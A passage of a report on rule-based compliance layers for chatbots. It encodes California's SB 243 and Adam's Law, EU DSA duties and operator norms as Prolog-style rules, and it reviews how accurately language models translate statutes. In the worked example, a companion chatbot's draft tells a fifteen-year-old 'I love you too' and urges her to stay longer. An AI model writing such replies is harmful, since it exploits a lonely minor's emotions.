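The reminder can also come late if the rule runs only when the chatbot drafts a reply. If one reply comes after 2 hours and 55 minutes and the next after 3 hours and 10 minutes, the first needs no reminder, and by the second the reminder is ten minutes overdue. The service needs a timer, or it must send the reminder early. Someone must decide whether a ten-minute break restarts the three-hour count, because the law refers only to "continuing" interactions.

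Most of the duties in SB 243 depend on more than the text of a reply:

| Duty | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Prevent sexual images for, or sexual demands of, a known minor | The reply or image, and what the operator knows about the user's age |
| Refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | The user's messages, and any referral already given |
| Tell a known minor that they are talking to an AI | A record of earlier notices |
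| Remind a known minor to take a break | A clock and the time of the last reminder |
| Tell users the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled | The design of the service and the conversation as a whole |
| Publish the suicide prevention protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | The operator's website and app |
| Report on crisis referrals every year from 1 July 2027 | Counts across all users |

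The first row is the only one where a single reply is nearly enough. If a user writes that life is pointless and the chatbot later drafts a cheerful reply about homework, the draft alone doesn't show that a crisis referral is missing. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which the law firm ZwillGen takes as a sign that simple keyword filters will not be enough.

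### The same chat under Adam's Law

Maya, a fifteen-year-old in Los Angeles, has told a companion app her age. She starts chatting at 4 pm. At 7:05 pm the chatbot drafts this reply: "I love you too. I feel so lonely when you leave. Stay a little longer."

SB 243 permits this reply because it contains no sexual image and does not tell Maya to engage in sexual conduct. The only problem is the break reminder, which was due at 7 pm.

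Under the main provisions of Adam's Law, the layer should stop the draft. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be capable of emotion, or discouraging the child from taking breaks, and the draft does all three. By default, the app must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Unless a parent had changed the setting, Maya's session would have ended at 5 pm.

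The rules for this law need new tags, such as `romantic_interest` and `claims_emotion`. Some of its other bans would be hard to tag from the reply alone. For example, operators must try to prevent praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", so the tagger would need to see what the child had written or done.

Adam's Law also treats an unknown age differently than SB 243 does. An operator must either determine the user's age by methods the law specifies or give all users the protections for children. Under the second option, the operator may relax the default settings, including the time limits, only for someone it actually knows is not a child. A user therefore no longer misses the protections because their age is unknown, as could happen under SB 243. Of the two rules above, California is moving from "block if minor" towards "block unless adult".

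### Rules that change on a date

Adam's Law deletes the SB 243 duties towards known minors, as the official digest that CalMatters (2026) reproduces also states. The deletion has no date of its own, so by California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the section with the new limits on replies and session length applies only from 1 July 2027. A rulebase can store the dates as facts:

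```
in_force(sb243_minors,  20260101, 20261231).
in_force(adam_children, 20270701, 99991231).
applies_on(Law, D) :- in_force(Law, From, To), From =< D, D =< To.
```

The dates are written as year, month and day, so a later date is always a larger number. The last date in the second line stands for "no end yet". For Maya's chat, the program gives three different results:

| Date of the chat | The 7:05 pm reply | Break reminder after three hours | One-hour limit |
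|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | may go | required | no |
| 1 March 2027 | may go | not required | no |
| 1 August 2027 | should be stopped | replaced by other notices and usage reminders | yes, by default |

As the texts stand, neither set of duties applies during a six-month gap. The duty to have a suicide prevention protocol and other laws that protect minors still apply throughout. If a developer replaced the old rules with the new ones on 1 January, this would hide the gap, because the layer would report violations of provisions not yet in force. The operator may well want to protect children in the meantime, but the layer should then show the user the operator's own norm as the reason.

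The query has to use the date of the reply, not the date of the check. If a court in 2028 examines a chat from December 2026, the program must apply the law of December 2026. It must also use the local time zone. Many servers use Coordinated Universal Time, in which 1 July begins when it is 5 pm on 30 June in Los Angeles. If a law takes effect in Los Angeles on 1 July, a program that uses the server's date would start applying it seven hours early.

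Adam's Law contains two versions of its section on safety audits, and which one applies depends on whether Assembly Bill 1405 becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. If a programmer tests this with `not(in_effect(ab1405))`, the program will use the first version until someone records in the rulebase that the bill is in effect.

### Federal and state law together

Once `part_of` facts link California to the United States, a reply is unlawful if either state or federal law forbids it, and a permission at one level does not cancel a ban at the other. SB 243 and Adam's Law both state that their duties are "cumulative" to those under other laws.

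The levels can also depend on each other. SB 243 takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal statute, so a rulebase that copies the definition needs a note of where it came from, in case Congress changes it. Adam's Law, for its part, does not require an operator to do anything that violates federal law. That is an exception to every duty in the chapter. In PROLEG, it could be one line if the duties share a conclusion:

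```
exception(state_duty(O, D), violates_federal_law(O, D)).
```

Someone still has to decide when the condition is true, which may take a court years.

*AI chatbot regulatory developments*, by Jones and Wirz, lists fifteen US states that have enacted chatbot laws and describes the various regimes as all applying at once. A federal bill, the GUARD Act, would add a ban on companion chatbots for minors. If it passed, a companion chatbot could not lawfully send Maya any reply, even a harmless one.

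### One chat, several jurisdictions

In a group chat, readers of the same reply may be under different laws. An operator can apply each user's own law or apply the strictest law to everyone:

```
hide_from(M, U)    :- unlawful(M, U).                  % each user's own
hide_from_all(M, R) :- in_room(U, R), unlawful(M, U).  % the strictest
```

Suppose Anna in Athens and Ben in Los Angeles share a room, and the chatbot drafts a reply that denies the Holocaust. The first rule hides the reply only from Anna, while the second hides it from everyone in the room. The 2024 prototype combines the two approaches by applying each author's own law but restricting the whole room while a minor is present.

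Applying each user's own law blocks less and gives each person an accurate reason. But it can make a conversation hard to follow, since Anna would see Ben's answer to a message hidden from her. It is also impossible if everyone shares a display or hears the same voice.

Applying the strictest law is simpler, but a single reader from a country that punishes insults to its king would then subject everyone in the room to that ban. A user could silence a discussion by joining through a VPN server in such a country. An unknown location would be even more restrictive, because a cautious program would have to combine the bans of every country in the rulebase.

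"Strictest" also has no clear meaning when one law requires what another forbids. Under Adam's Law, an operator that knows a child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. If the family moves to Germany and asks the operator to delete the data, European data protection law may require it to do so. In such a conflict, the program should return "cannot tell" and pass the case to a lawyer.

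Existing logic programs for choosing between legal systems identify the one law that governs a dispute between private parties. *Implementation of Choice of Jurisdiction and Law in Private International Law* (Giordano, 2021) describes an extension of PROLEG that determines which country's courts can hear a dispute and which country's law decides it. *Reasoning About Applicable Law in Private International Law in Logic Programming* (Satoh, Baldoni and Giordano) covers renvoi, in which one country's rules refer a case to another legal system, which may refer it back. Criminal bans and chatbot statutes usually don't override each other, so a compliance layer has to check a reply against every law whose terms cover it.

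For most group chats, the better default is to check each message against each user's own law, and to apply the strictest law only to text that everyone must see in the same form. Applying the strictest law is less of a problem for a chatbot's replies than for messages people write, because the chatbot can draft another answer that is lawful for both readers, while blocking Ben's message suppresses what he wanted to say.

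## Why the legal and ethical checks are kept apart

Keeping the legal and ethical checks separate lets the operator see which kind of rule a reply violated, and the operator's next step depends on this. Merging the checks into a single verdict would lose that information without changing which replies are withheld, since a violation of either set of rules is enough to stop a reply.

### Four results

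Two checks that can each find a violation or not give four results:

```
result(M, U, both)         :- unlawful(M, U), unethical(M, U).
result(M, U, legal_only)   :- unlawful(M, U), not(unethical(M, U)).
result(M, U, ethical_only) :- not(unlawful(M, U)), unethical(M, U).
result(M, U, clear)        :- not(unlawful(M, U)), not(unethical(M, U)).
```

Exactly one of these rules succeeds for any reply and user. The result `clear` means only that the program could not prove a violation.

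| Result | Draft reply | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|
| clear | An account of how historians know what happened at Auschwitz | Send it |
| legal_only | The complete lyrics of a recent song | Withhold it, cite copyright law, offer a summary |
| ethical_only | A Holocaust denial for Ben in California | Withhold it, cite the operator's norm, write a correct answer |
| both | The same denial for Anna in Greece | Withhold it, record both grounds, write a correct answer, alert the legal team |

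In the second row, the operator's own norms don't mention copyright. This is plausible because many laws have little to do with decency. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of how often AI agents break EU law while carrying out harmless requests, includes copyright and competition law among its six categories.

An operator can make exceptions more freely when only its own norm applies. If a history teacher in Los Angeles wants a sample of denial to critique in class, the operator can add an exception the same day, but for a teacher in Athens, the exception would have to come from Greek law.

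The 2024 prototype can produce only three of the four results. It never reports a legal violation alone, because its legal check covers only Holocaust denial, which its ethical check reports everywhere. Fillies and colleagues therefore never had to handle a law stricter than the platform's norms. An operator most needs to give the reason in that case, because it is blocking something it would otherwise have allowed.

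### Counter-speech

Counter-speech argues against a hateful statement instead of only removing it. The paper describes the chat application as using counter-speech when a message is unethical but lawful. The 2024 prototype has GPT-3.5 write 50 to 100 words in the user's language, as an observer, explaining the problem with the message to someone of the user's national origin. The Californian who denies the Holocaust would then get a reply in English that argues against the denial.

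Other parts of the paper contradict this. In the two-user example, the Greek user also gets counter-speech, in Greek, which mentions that the statement is illegal in Greece. A screenshot shows counter-speech with a German warning about a post that breaks both the community guidelines and national law. In the architecture overview, the language model writes the counter-speech before the compliance check runs, so the text could not be based on the verdict. An operator that copies the design should run the check first, because otherwise a Californian may get counter-speech stating that denial is a crime.

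Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this kind of personalised counter-speech on a large scale, and that using the country of origin could produce unsuitable texts. They consider the risk of unsuitable texts minimal because language models have safeguards against discrimination and hate. Those safeguards would not prevent a text that is merely condescending, such as one that explains the German occupation to a Greek historian.

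When a chatbot wrote the denial, there may be no hateful author to persuade. If the model made a mistake, the user needs a correct answer. Counter-speech makes sense if the user asked for the denial. The chatbot can then argue against it in its next draft, which goes through the same two checks.

### Authors, scope and pace of change

The people who know the law rarely decide what a company's chatbot should be like. *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system that first had both kinds of norm inside the planner, with legal norms as preconditions of tasks and ethical norms as costs. The team then moved them into separate modules, because different experts should supply the specialised knowledge each module needs. Similarly, a Greek lawyer could review the Greek bans in a chatbot's rulebase without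 having to judge how much toxicity the operator should tolerate.

The legal and ethical rules also differ in scope. *Align on the Fly* (2023) collected rules that a chatbot could look up before it answers. It took 953,747 legal rules from two Chinese state databases, and 4,031 moral rules from school textbooks, a collection of social norms, and the guidelines of 57 companies and associations. The ratio is not very informative, because the project gathered nearly all Chinese law but only a sample of the social norms. For an operator, the more important difference is that the legal rules apply to one country. A chatbot that serves forty countries needs a set of legal rules for each, but it can use one set of its own norms for all of them.

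Laws usually change on published dates, as Adam's Law will in 2027, and the old version still applies to chats from before the change. An operator can change its own norms overnight. If the rulebases are separate, changing one doesn't require a lawyer to approve the other again.

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, give similar engineering reasons for building an ethical check as a separate layer. Developers can test it without the chatbot, adapt it to new circumstances and reuse it with another system. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper does not measure any of them.

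Large companies already separate complaints about illegal content from complaints about breaches of their own rules. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reproduces Facebook's German form for illegal content. On the form, users enter the country whose law the post breaks, and are directed to the Help Centre for complaints under Facebook's own Community Standards. In its 2024 report under EU rules, OpenAI says that ChatGPT users can flag an item as potentially illegal or as a breach of its terms. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* also links to a separate form for illegal content.

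### The duty to state the ground

EU law requires some services to make this distinction. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies when a hosting service removes, hides or demotes something a user provided because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms and conditions. The service must then explain the restriction to the users it affects.

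The explanation, called a statement of reasons, depends on the ground for the decision. If the service considers the content illegal, Article 17 requires it to cite the legal ground and explain why the content is illegal under it. If the content breaks the terms, the service must cite the contractual ground and explain why the content violates it. The statement must also describe any use of automated means in the decision and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Because the DSA largely leaves the definition of illegal content to the member states, a statement about a denial posted in Greece would have to cite Greek law.

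A merged verdict could not supply this information, and the 2024 prototype supplies only part of it. Its answer labels the violation as legal or ethical, but gives only "Holocaust Denial" as the reason and cites no provision. The legal facts in the 2025 prototype include a citation, but the explanation would still have to come from elsewhere, such as the counter-speech.

#### Whether the duty covers a chatbot's replies

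A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. This definition covers a chat platform that stores people's messages, which is the case the prototypes address. It doesn't cover a chatbot's reply, because the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that model outputs fall outside the definition, but argue that users' prompts and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that paying users can set up and share) meet it.

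Article 17 would probably require OpenAI to give a custom GPT's creator a statement of reasons if it removed the GPT for being built to deny the Holocaust. It probably doesn't require one when a compliance layer withholds a draft that the model wrote. Prompts are less clear, because refusing to answer a prompt does not hide it from the person who typed it, but deleting a stored conversation might count as a restriction.

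ChatGPT's new legal status doesn't resolve this. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet further duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk that the service spreads illegal content. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer prompts.

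ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) leaves open whether the chat function will ever receive its own designation. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a search engine is a hosting service, but they acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus.

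The Commission could have chosen the label "very large online platform" instead. The Next Web argues that that label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material. Article 17 would cover a chatbot's replies only under a similar assumption, that the user provided them.

An operator that explains why it withheld a draft therefore probably does more than the DSA requires. The explanation is most useful when the user can't get what they asked for, as with the lyrics. If the chatbot replaces a false answer with a correct one, a notice about the discarded draft might only confuse the user. In either case, the operator should record the ground for withholding the draft, because it may later have to defend the decision.

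### Where the ethical rules come from

Anyone can look up the text behind a legal rule, but an ethical rule has no such text unless the operator writes one. The published systems get their rules in quite different ways.

The Prova prototypes use fixed lists. In the 2024 version, the list contains Holocaust denial and other hate speech above a certain severity. A fixed list is easy to read and test, but a new kind of harmful reply gets through until someone adds it.

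#### Rules learned from marked examples

Dyoub and colleagues thought it impossible to write all the necessary rules by hand. A company's code of conduct may require honesty and empathy without describing what these involve in a particular conversation. The 2019 system therefore starts with a few rules in answer set programming and learns others through inductive logic programming, a method that searches for rules that fit marked examples. A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the relevant facts, then marks the answer as unethical or not.

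The paper works through examples from a shop's chatbot:

1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, and no evidence supports this. The trainer marks the answer as unethical. The program's first rule is far too broad, since it makes every answer unethical.
2. The trainer marks an answer with supporting evidence as acceptable. The program goes back to the facts of the first case and adds a condition: an answer is unethical if no evidence supports it.
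3. The chatbot claims that customers will become fat without the product. This exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it as unethical.
4. Another answer exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The trainer marks it as acceptable.

After the fourth example, the program has two rules (the names are slightly tidied):

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_support_evidence(X).
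unethical(X) :- answer(X), spread_false_belief(X).
```

The same paper calls it unethical to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad, but neither rule prevents this if the answer contains no unsupported or false claim. Under these rules, a companion chatbot could exploit Maya's loneliness as long as it said nothing untrue. This gap comes from the trainer's decision in the fourth example.

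The 2021 system adds a rule about slogans that sound good but have nothing to do with the question:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitive_slogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

In the example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the chatbot answers that it is environmentally friendly. The program has no information about whether this slogan is relevant, so it assumes that the slogan is irrelevant (negation as failure) and reports the answer as unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program withdraws the verdict. Even if the customer had specifically asked for a green product, the program would wrongly report the answer as unethical until someone added that fact.

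If the 2021 system has no rule for a case, a human expert marks the answer and the program learns a new rule from it. The system sends a notice to the person or chatbot that wrote the answer, but it does not block anything. Dyoub and colleagues tested it on only a very small set of examples and set up a website to collect more. They write that a logical proof could show that the system follows its specification, but someone still has to specify what moral behaviour in customer service is.

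#### Precaution and deference

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, start from moral principles rather than examples. A tagger rates the uncertainty of a model's answer as low, medium or high, using signs such as how much several answers to the same question differ. Three Prolog facts each pair one level with an action. At high uncertainty, the chatbot warns the user and refers them to an expert. At medium uncertainty, it answers in part and names a source to consult. At low uncertainty, it answers in full but adds a disclaimer.

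The paper calls the principles behind these three actions precaution, deference and responsibility. Three more facts contain an explanation for the user. In one example, someone asks how Canada's carbon price will affect small farms' costs. The uncertainty is medium, so the user gets a partial answer and a reference to a government plan.

The program would work the same without the moral vocabulary, because it only looks up one of three tags. None of the actions blocks a reply, and none depends on what the reply claims. If a model denied the Holocaust in the same way every time, the tagger could rate the uncertainty as low, and the denial would go out with a disclaimer. These rules could help a chatbot express doubt about a medical question, but they cannot replace a check of the content.

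### Ranking the lawful options

The 2024 prototype treats an ethical norm as a test that a message passes or fails. Hayashi and colleagues instead use the law to remove options and ethics to choose among the rest. Their example is a job site that moves a user's personal data between servers to produce recommendations. The planner chooses between two datasets, two servers on the way to the processing, two processing methods and two servers on the way back, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible plans.

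The user has not agreed to the use of the second dataset for recommendations, so the legal checker rejects the eight plans that include it. Six ethical norms rank the other eight plans, favouring fewer categories of data, less sensitive data, transfers within the EU, safer servers, less busy servers and less biased processing.

The checker combines the six rankings with Copeland's rule, a voting method. It compares every plan with every other plan. In each comparison, the plan that ranks higher under more norms gets 1 point and the other gets 0. If they tie, each gets ½. The plan with the most points wins.

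Plans 1 and 4, for example, are identical except that plan 1 uses a server in the EU in both directions, while plan 4 uses one outside the EU. Plan 1 ranks higher under the norms on location and safety, plan 4 ranks higher under the norm on busy servers, and the other three norms rank neither above the other. Plan 1 therefore wins by two norms to one. It also beats the six remaining plans, which gives it 7 points out of 7. The two plans in second place have 5 points each.

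A chatbot could similarly write several drafts, discard the unlawful ones and send the highest-ranked one that remains. This suits norms such as kindness or brevity, which a reply can satisfy to varying degrees. But comparing the drafts in pairs may not produce a winner. If the rankings under three norms are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two norms to one, so all three drafts get 1 point. Hayashi and colleagues allow some norms to take priority over others, which can break such ties.

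A ranking also has no minimum standard. If every lawful draft for Ben denied the Holocaust, the layer would send the highest-ranked one. An operator therefore needs some norms that block a reply outright, as in the 2024 prototype. The operator can then rank the drafts that pass.

Keeping the modules apart also takes extra time. In this example, the planner creates plans without the legal rules, and the legal checker then rejects half of them. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that the planner could take some norms into account from the start. For a chatbot, this would mean putting the most important rules into the model's instructions so fewer drafts fail the checks.

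### House policy, moral terms and conflicting demands

A critic could fairly call much of what these systems treat as "ethical" house policy. Fillies and colleagues give a chat service's community guidelines as an example of ethical norms. Dyoub and colleagues base theirs on company codes and mention brand loyalty and profit margins among the benefits of ethical chatbots. *Align on the Fly* counts a rule from the financial company S&P Global about accepting gifts as a moral rule. Even the job site's preference for less busy servers counts as an ethical norm.

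That is a good reason to rename the ethical check, but not to merge it with the legal one. The ethical check needs norms that the operator has adopted and can change, and house policy qualifies. The wording matters most in messages to the user, where "this reply breaks our rules" is accurate but "this reply is unethical" presents a company's decision as a moral fact. An operator that wants its norms to have more authority could ask ethicists to help set them, as Dyoub and colleagues recommend.

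The legal and ethical rules also cannot be separated by subject, because many laws contain moral terms. The British Nationality Act requires "good character", and Adam's Law restricts flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". *EU-Agent-Bench* lists discrimination and scientific misconduct as categories of illegal behaviour, although most people would also consider both unethical.

It is more practical to sort rules by who can change them. A rule belongs in the ethical check if the operator can repeal it alone, and in the legal check if only a legislature or a court can change it. A ban on discrimination can then appear in both checks, with different conditions, and both versions can use the same tags.

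This doesn't define "disproportionate" for the program. Using a language model to decide may again confuse what is offensive with what is illegal. Most of the posts that the 2025 prototype classed as illegal were lawful. It is more honest to state the assumption in the answer, as the British Nationality Act program did with good character. A legal check could likewise report that a reply is unlawful *if* the praise is disproportionate, and leave a person to decide whether it is.

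The two checks may also conflict when a rule requires the chatbot to say something. For example, SB 243 requires a companion chatbot to tell a known minor that it is an AI, while a role-playing service may have a norm that its characters never admit this. Here the law should take priority, and the operator can easily add an exception to its norm. Checks that contain only bans can't conflict, because the chatbot can always write something else or, at worst, nothing.

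The choice is harder if the law forbids something that the operator considers a duty. Suppose a country bans chatbots from giving information about contraception, and an operator's norms require honest answers to health questions. If the legal check takes priority, the layer withholds the answer, and the operator still has to decide whether to offer a health chatbot there under that restriction. In a merged rulebase, the conflict might appear only as a priority between two rules, which nobody but the programmer reads. With separate checks, the layer can record every answer that the legal check blocked but the operator's norms required, so the operator can see how often this happens.

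## Legal rules written by language models

Before a legal check can run, someone has to write the law as logic rules. Fariba Sadri took two months to translate most of the British Nationality Act, and a chatbot with users in forty countries would need many such statutes translated. In the 2025 prototype, language models write the rules during the chat.

### How the 2025 prototype writes its rules

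Fillies and colleagues put no legislation into the program themselves. Its table of legal facts starts empty and grows as users from new places arrive:

1. A user posts a message, which reaches the moderation service with the user's location.
2. The service asks Prova whether the rulebase already has facts for that location. If it does, the process skips to step 6.
3. If it doesn't, a first agent (a language model with a fixed task) lists the relevant laws. It runs on a small, cheap model that the paper calls GPT-4o-nano. For each law, it returns the name, citation, jurisdiction, year and a brief description.
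4. A second agent, which runs on GPT-4o, turns this list into `isIllegal` facts. Its instructions allow only the 54 labels that the tagger uses.
5. The service loads the facts into the rulebase. The server's administrator gets a direct message with the new facts, the region and the context of the message.
6. The service tags the message and runs the legal check as usual.

The program therefore judges the first message from a new region by rules that did not exist when the user wrote it. Fillies and colleagues describe no approval step, so the facts take effect whether or not the administrator reads them.

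In the format the paper prints, the second agent receives a citation and a brief description of each law but not its text, so GPT-4o has to fill in the rest from its training. The facts can also go out of date, because the service writes new ones only for a location that has none. If the prototype had generated facts for California in September 2025, it would not have looked for Senate Bill 243 when the governor approved it a month later. The first agent returns the year of each law, but an `isIllegal` fact has no place to store it.

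The paper presents this generator as a first step for people who lack the time or money to write rules, and it calls human oversight and legal validation necessary. It reports that the generated facts contained no syntax errors, but not how many of them state the law correctly.

### Five citations checked against the law

The paper prints four facts about federal law and one about California law. The table compares them with the United States Code and the California Penal Code.

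| Label in the fact | Citation | What the provision covers |
|---|---|---|
| `dangerous_conspiracy` with `stochastic_terrorism` | 18 U.S.C. § 371 | An agreement between two or more people to commit a federal offence or defraud the United States, followed by an act to carry it out |
| `explicit_minor` | 18 U.S.C. § 2252A | Distributing, receiving, possessing or advertising sexual images of children |
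| `nonconsensual` | 18 U.S.C. § 2241 | Sexual acts forced on someone by violence or grave threats, mainly in federal prisons and other places under federal jurisdiction |
| `sexual_harassment` | 18 U.S.C. § 2244A | Nothing, because this section does not exist |
| `extremist_symbols` with `symbolic_threat` | California Penal Code § 11411 | Hanging a noose, displaying a swastika or burning a cross on property in order to terrorise people |

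The chapter on sexual abuse has no section between 2244 and 2245. Section 2244 covers abusive sexual contact, which means touching, so a crude remark in a chat cannot violate it. Under the prototype's fact, any such remark from a user recorded as `usa` would still count as a federal crime. The chat system then posts the supposed violation and the citation in the channel, where other users can read them.

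The citation of section 371 seems to come from confusing two meanings of "conspiracy". The label `dangerous_conspiracy` belongs to the public safety category, next to panic-inducing claims, so it presumably refers to conspiracy theories. Section 371 is about criminal agreements, and someone who posts alone about a secret world government has not made one.

Section 2252A covers the right subject, but it concerns images and videos, and the tagger reads only text. A message that advertises or requests such images can break this law, but a sexual description of a child in words would have to fall under a different one. Section 2241 punishes assaults, not messages about them. If `nonconsensual` refers to intimate images shared without permission, the relevant federal law is the Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, a year after GPT-4o was released.

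The Californian fact rightly requires both a symbol and a threat, but section 11411 covers physical symbols on someone's property or in places such as schools and cemeteries. A swastika in a chat message probably would not count.

The prototype can also be right to block a message but give a wrong citation. In the paper's example, an adult blackmails a young person for more pictures. That message may well break federal law, for instance section 2251, which covers inducing minors to produce sexual images. An operator who checked only whether the prototype blocked the message would not notice if the reason shown to the user cited a section that does not exist.

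### Code that runs and is wrong

All five facts load into Prova without an error. Code that does not run is the least dangerous mistake a language model can make here, because a computer reports a missing bracket or an undefined predicate at once. Loading the code does not reveal that section 371 is about something else, because that requires a comparison with the law. If lawyers disagree about what a provision means, a program can be a defensible translation and still give an answer that many of them reject.

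In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into a formal language for norms. Three translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm. Two of these placed obligations on the wrong people, and in one of the two, GPT-4 had written the correct expectation in a comment beside the code. This was a very small test of an old model, but newer models make similar mistakes in larger tests.

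#### Twenty traffic rules

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used GPT-4.1 to translate twenty traffic rules into Prolog. The rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line. The team compared three methods, all of which gave the model a list of 60 existing predicates:

- **Plain English.** The model received the rule and 19 translated examples.
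- **Controlled English.** The model received the same number of examples, but both they and the rule were in a restricted form of English that leaves less room for ambiguity.
- **Four stages.** The model received no examples. The prompt told it to identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene with everything the rule leaves unsaid, translate the result into logic, and present it in a fixed format.

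People then judged whether each program ran and was faithful to the rule. The four-stage method got 15 rules right (75%), plain English 12 (60%) and controlled English 11 (55%). This ranking is uncertain because the four-stage and plain-English methods had different results on only five rules, of which the four-stage method got four right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

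The individual errors are more informative. One rule applies to lanes for traffic that goes straight ahead or turns left, but with plain English the model wrote "and" instead of "or". The same mistake could be serious in a rule about speech. Section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code covers approving of, denying or playing down Nazi genocide. If a model joined these with "and", a reply that only denied the Holocaust would pass the check.

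The model also did not make vague terms precise, writing predicates such as `safe_distance` without specifying a distance in metres. A generated rule for the "disproportionate" flattery in Adam's Law would probably be just as vague.

#### Permits in the Netherlands

A larger experiment compared generated rules with rules already in official use. A Dutch government website uses decision models that experts wrote by hand to tell people whether they need a permit for a project such as a wind turbine. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, gave GPT-5.1 the legal text behind 95 of these models and had it write its own versions. For 58 of them, Graus could run both versions on the same inputs, with 13,080 input combinations in total. The two versions agreed on only 51% to 53% of combinations on average, even though the prompt listed the inputs and outputs that each program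 should have.

Comparing the structure of the generated and official rules was a poor way to judge whether they would give the same answers. The generated rules for wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 to the official ones, where 1 means identical, but gave the same answer only 30% of the time. The rules for alarm systems had a similarity of only 0.37 because GPT-5.1 had removed steps that did nothing, yet they always gave the same answer as the official ones.

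The average probably understates what GPT-5.1 can do, because Graus switched off its step-by-step reasoning and gave it a single example, and the test counts rare combinations as heavily as common ones. The choice of example also made a large difference. In the better of the two settings, 19 of the 58 programs matched the official version perfectly in at least one of five attempts, but an operator without an official version would not know which attempts matched.

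#### DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, state housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. A model receives the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or writes a Prolog program that computes the answer.

The main results are for a hard subset of 251 tasks. The team had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs per task and kept the tasks on which at least one program failed. People then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. The table gives the best score by any off-the-shelf model on each part. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show macro F1 as a percentage.

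| Part of the hard subset | Tasks | Best score with Prolog | Best direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 80 | 95.5 | 47.0 |
| Amount of tax owed | 35 | 45.8 | 41.2 |
| Tax questions, yes or no | 30 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 46.8 | 32.1 |

These scores are a poor guide to ordinary cases, because a strong model had already failed every task in the subset. The selection also puts Prolog at a disadvantage, since the team chose tasks that Prolog programs had failed rather than tasks that direct answers had failed. With so few tasks, the margin of error is often more than fifteen points in each direction.

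Prolog clearly helped with baggage fees, where the rules are fixed and the work is mostly arithmetic. But for most models, it helped only when the prompt contained worked examples. o3 scored 90.8% on this part with the examples and 18.5% without them.

Dou and colleagues found that a large share of the errors were usable outputs that gave the wrong answer. They also examined the cases on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. In housing law, 94% to 97% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule or misreading its conditions, and only 3% to 7% were programming bugs.

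The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But newer models have not always done better on this kind of task. GPT-5.1 mostly did better than its successor, GPT-5.2, in four of the five parts of DeonticBench.

### When people write the statutes

People can write a compliance layer's rules once, so that the model only has to supply the facts for each message rather than translate a whole statute. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) measured how much this helps, using 100 invented cases in which a model has to calculate someone's federal tax under nine sections of the tax code.

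In the first setting, the model translated both the law and the facts of the case into Prolog. In the second, it used a human-written translation of the law and received five similar cases with their Prolog versions as examples. A case counted as unanswered if the program failed to run properly or took more than ten seconds. Each cell below gives the number of correct, wrong and unanswered cases.

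| Model | Model translates law and facts | People translate the law |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1 / 43 / 56 | 70 / 27 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Llama 3.3, a fairly small model, was useless at translating tax law but solved 70 cases once people had translated it. This is encouraging for a compliance layer, which needs a cheap and fast model to read every message. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, improved only from 38 correct cases to 40. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hand-written law and how much from the five examples.

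The tax cases avoid the ambiguity of real law, because the people who built the dataset had edited the nine sections so that every case had one right answer. Few laws on harmful speech are clear enough to give one right answer in every case.

### Nine readings of the same law

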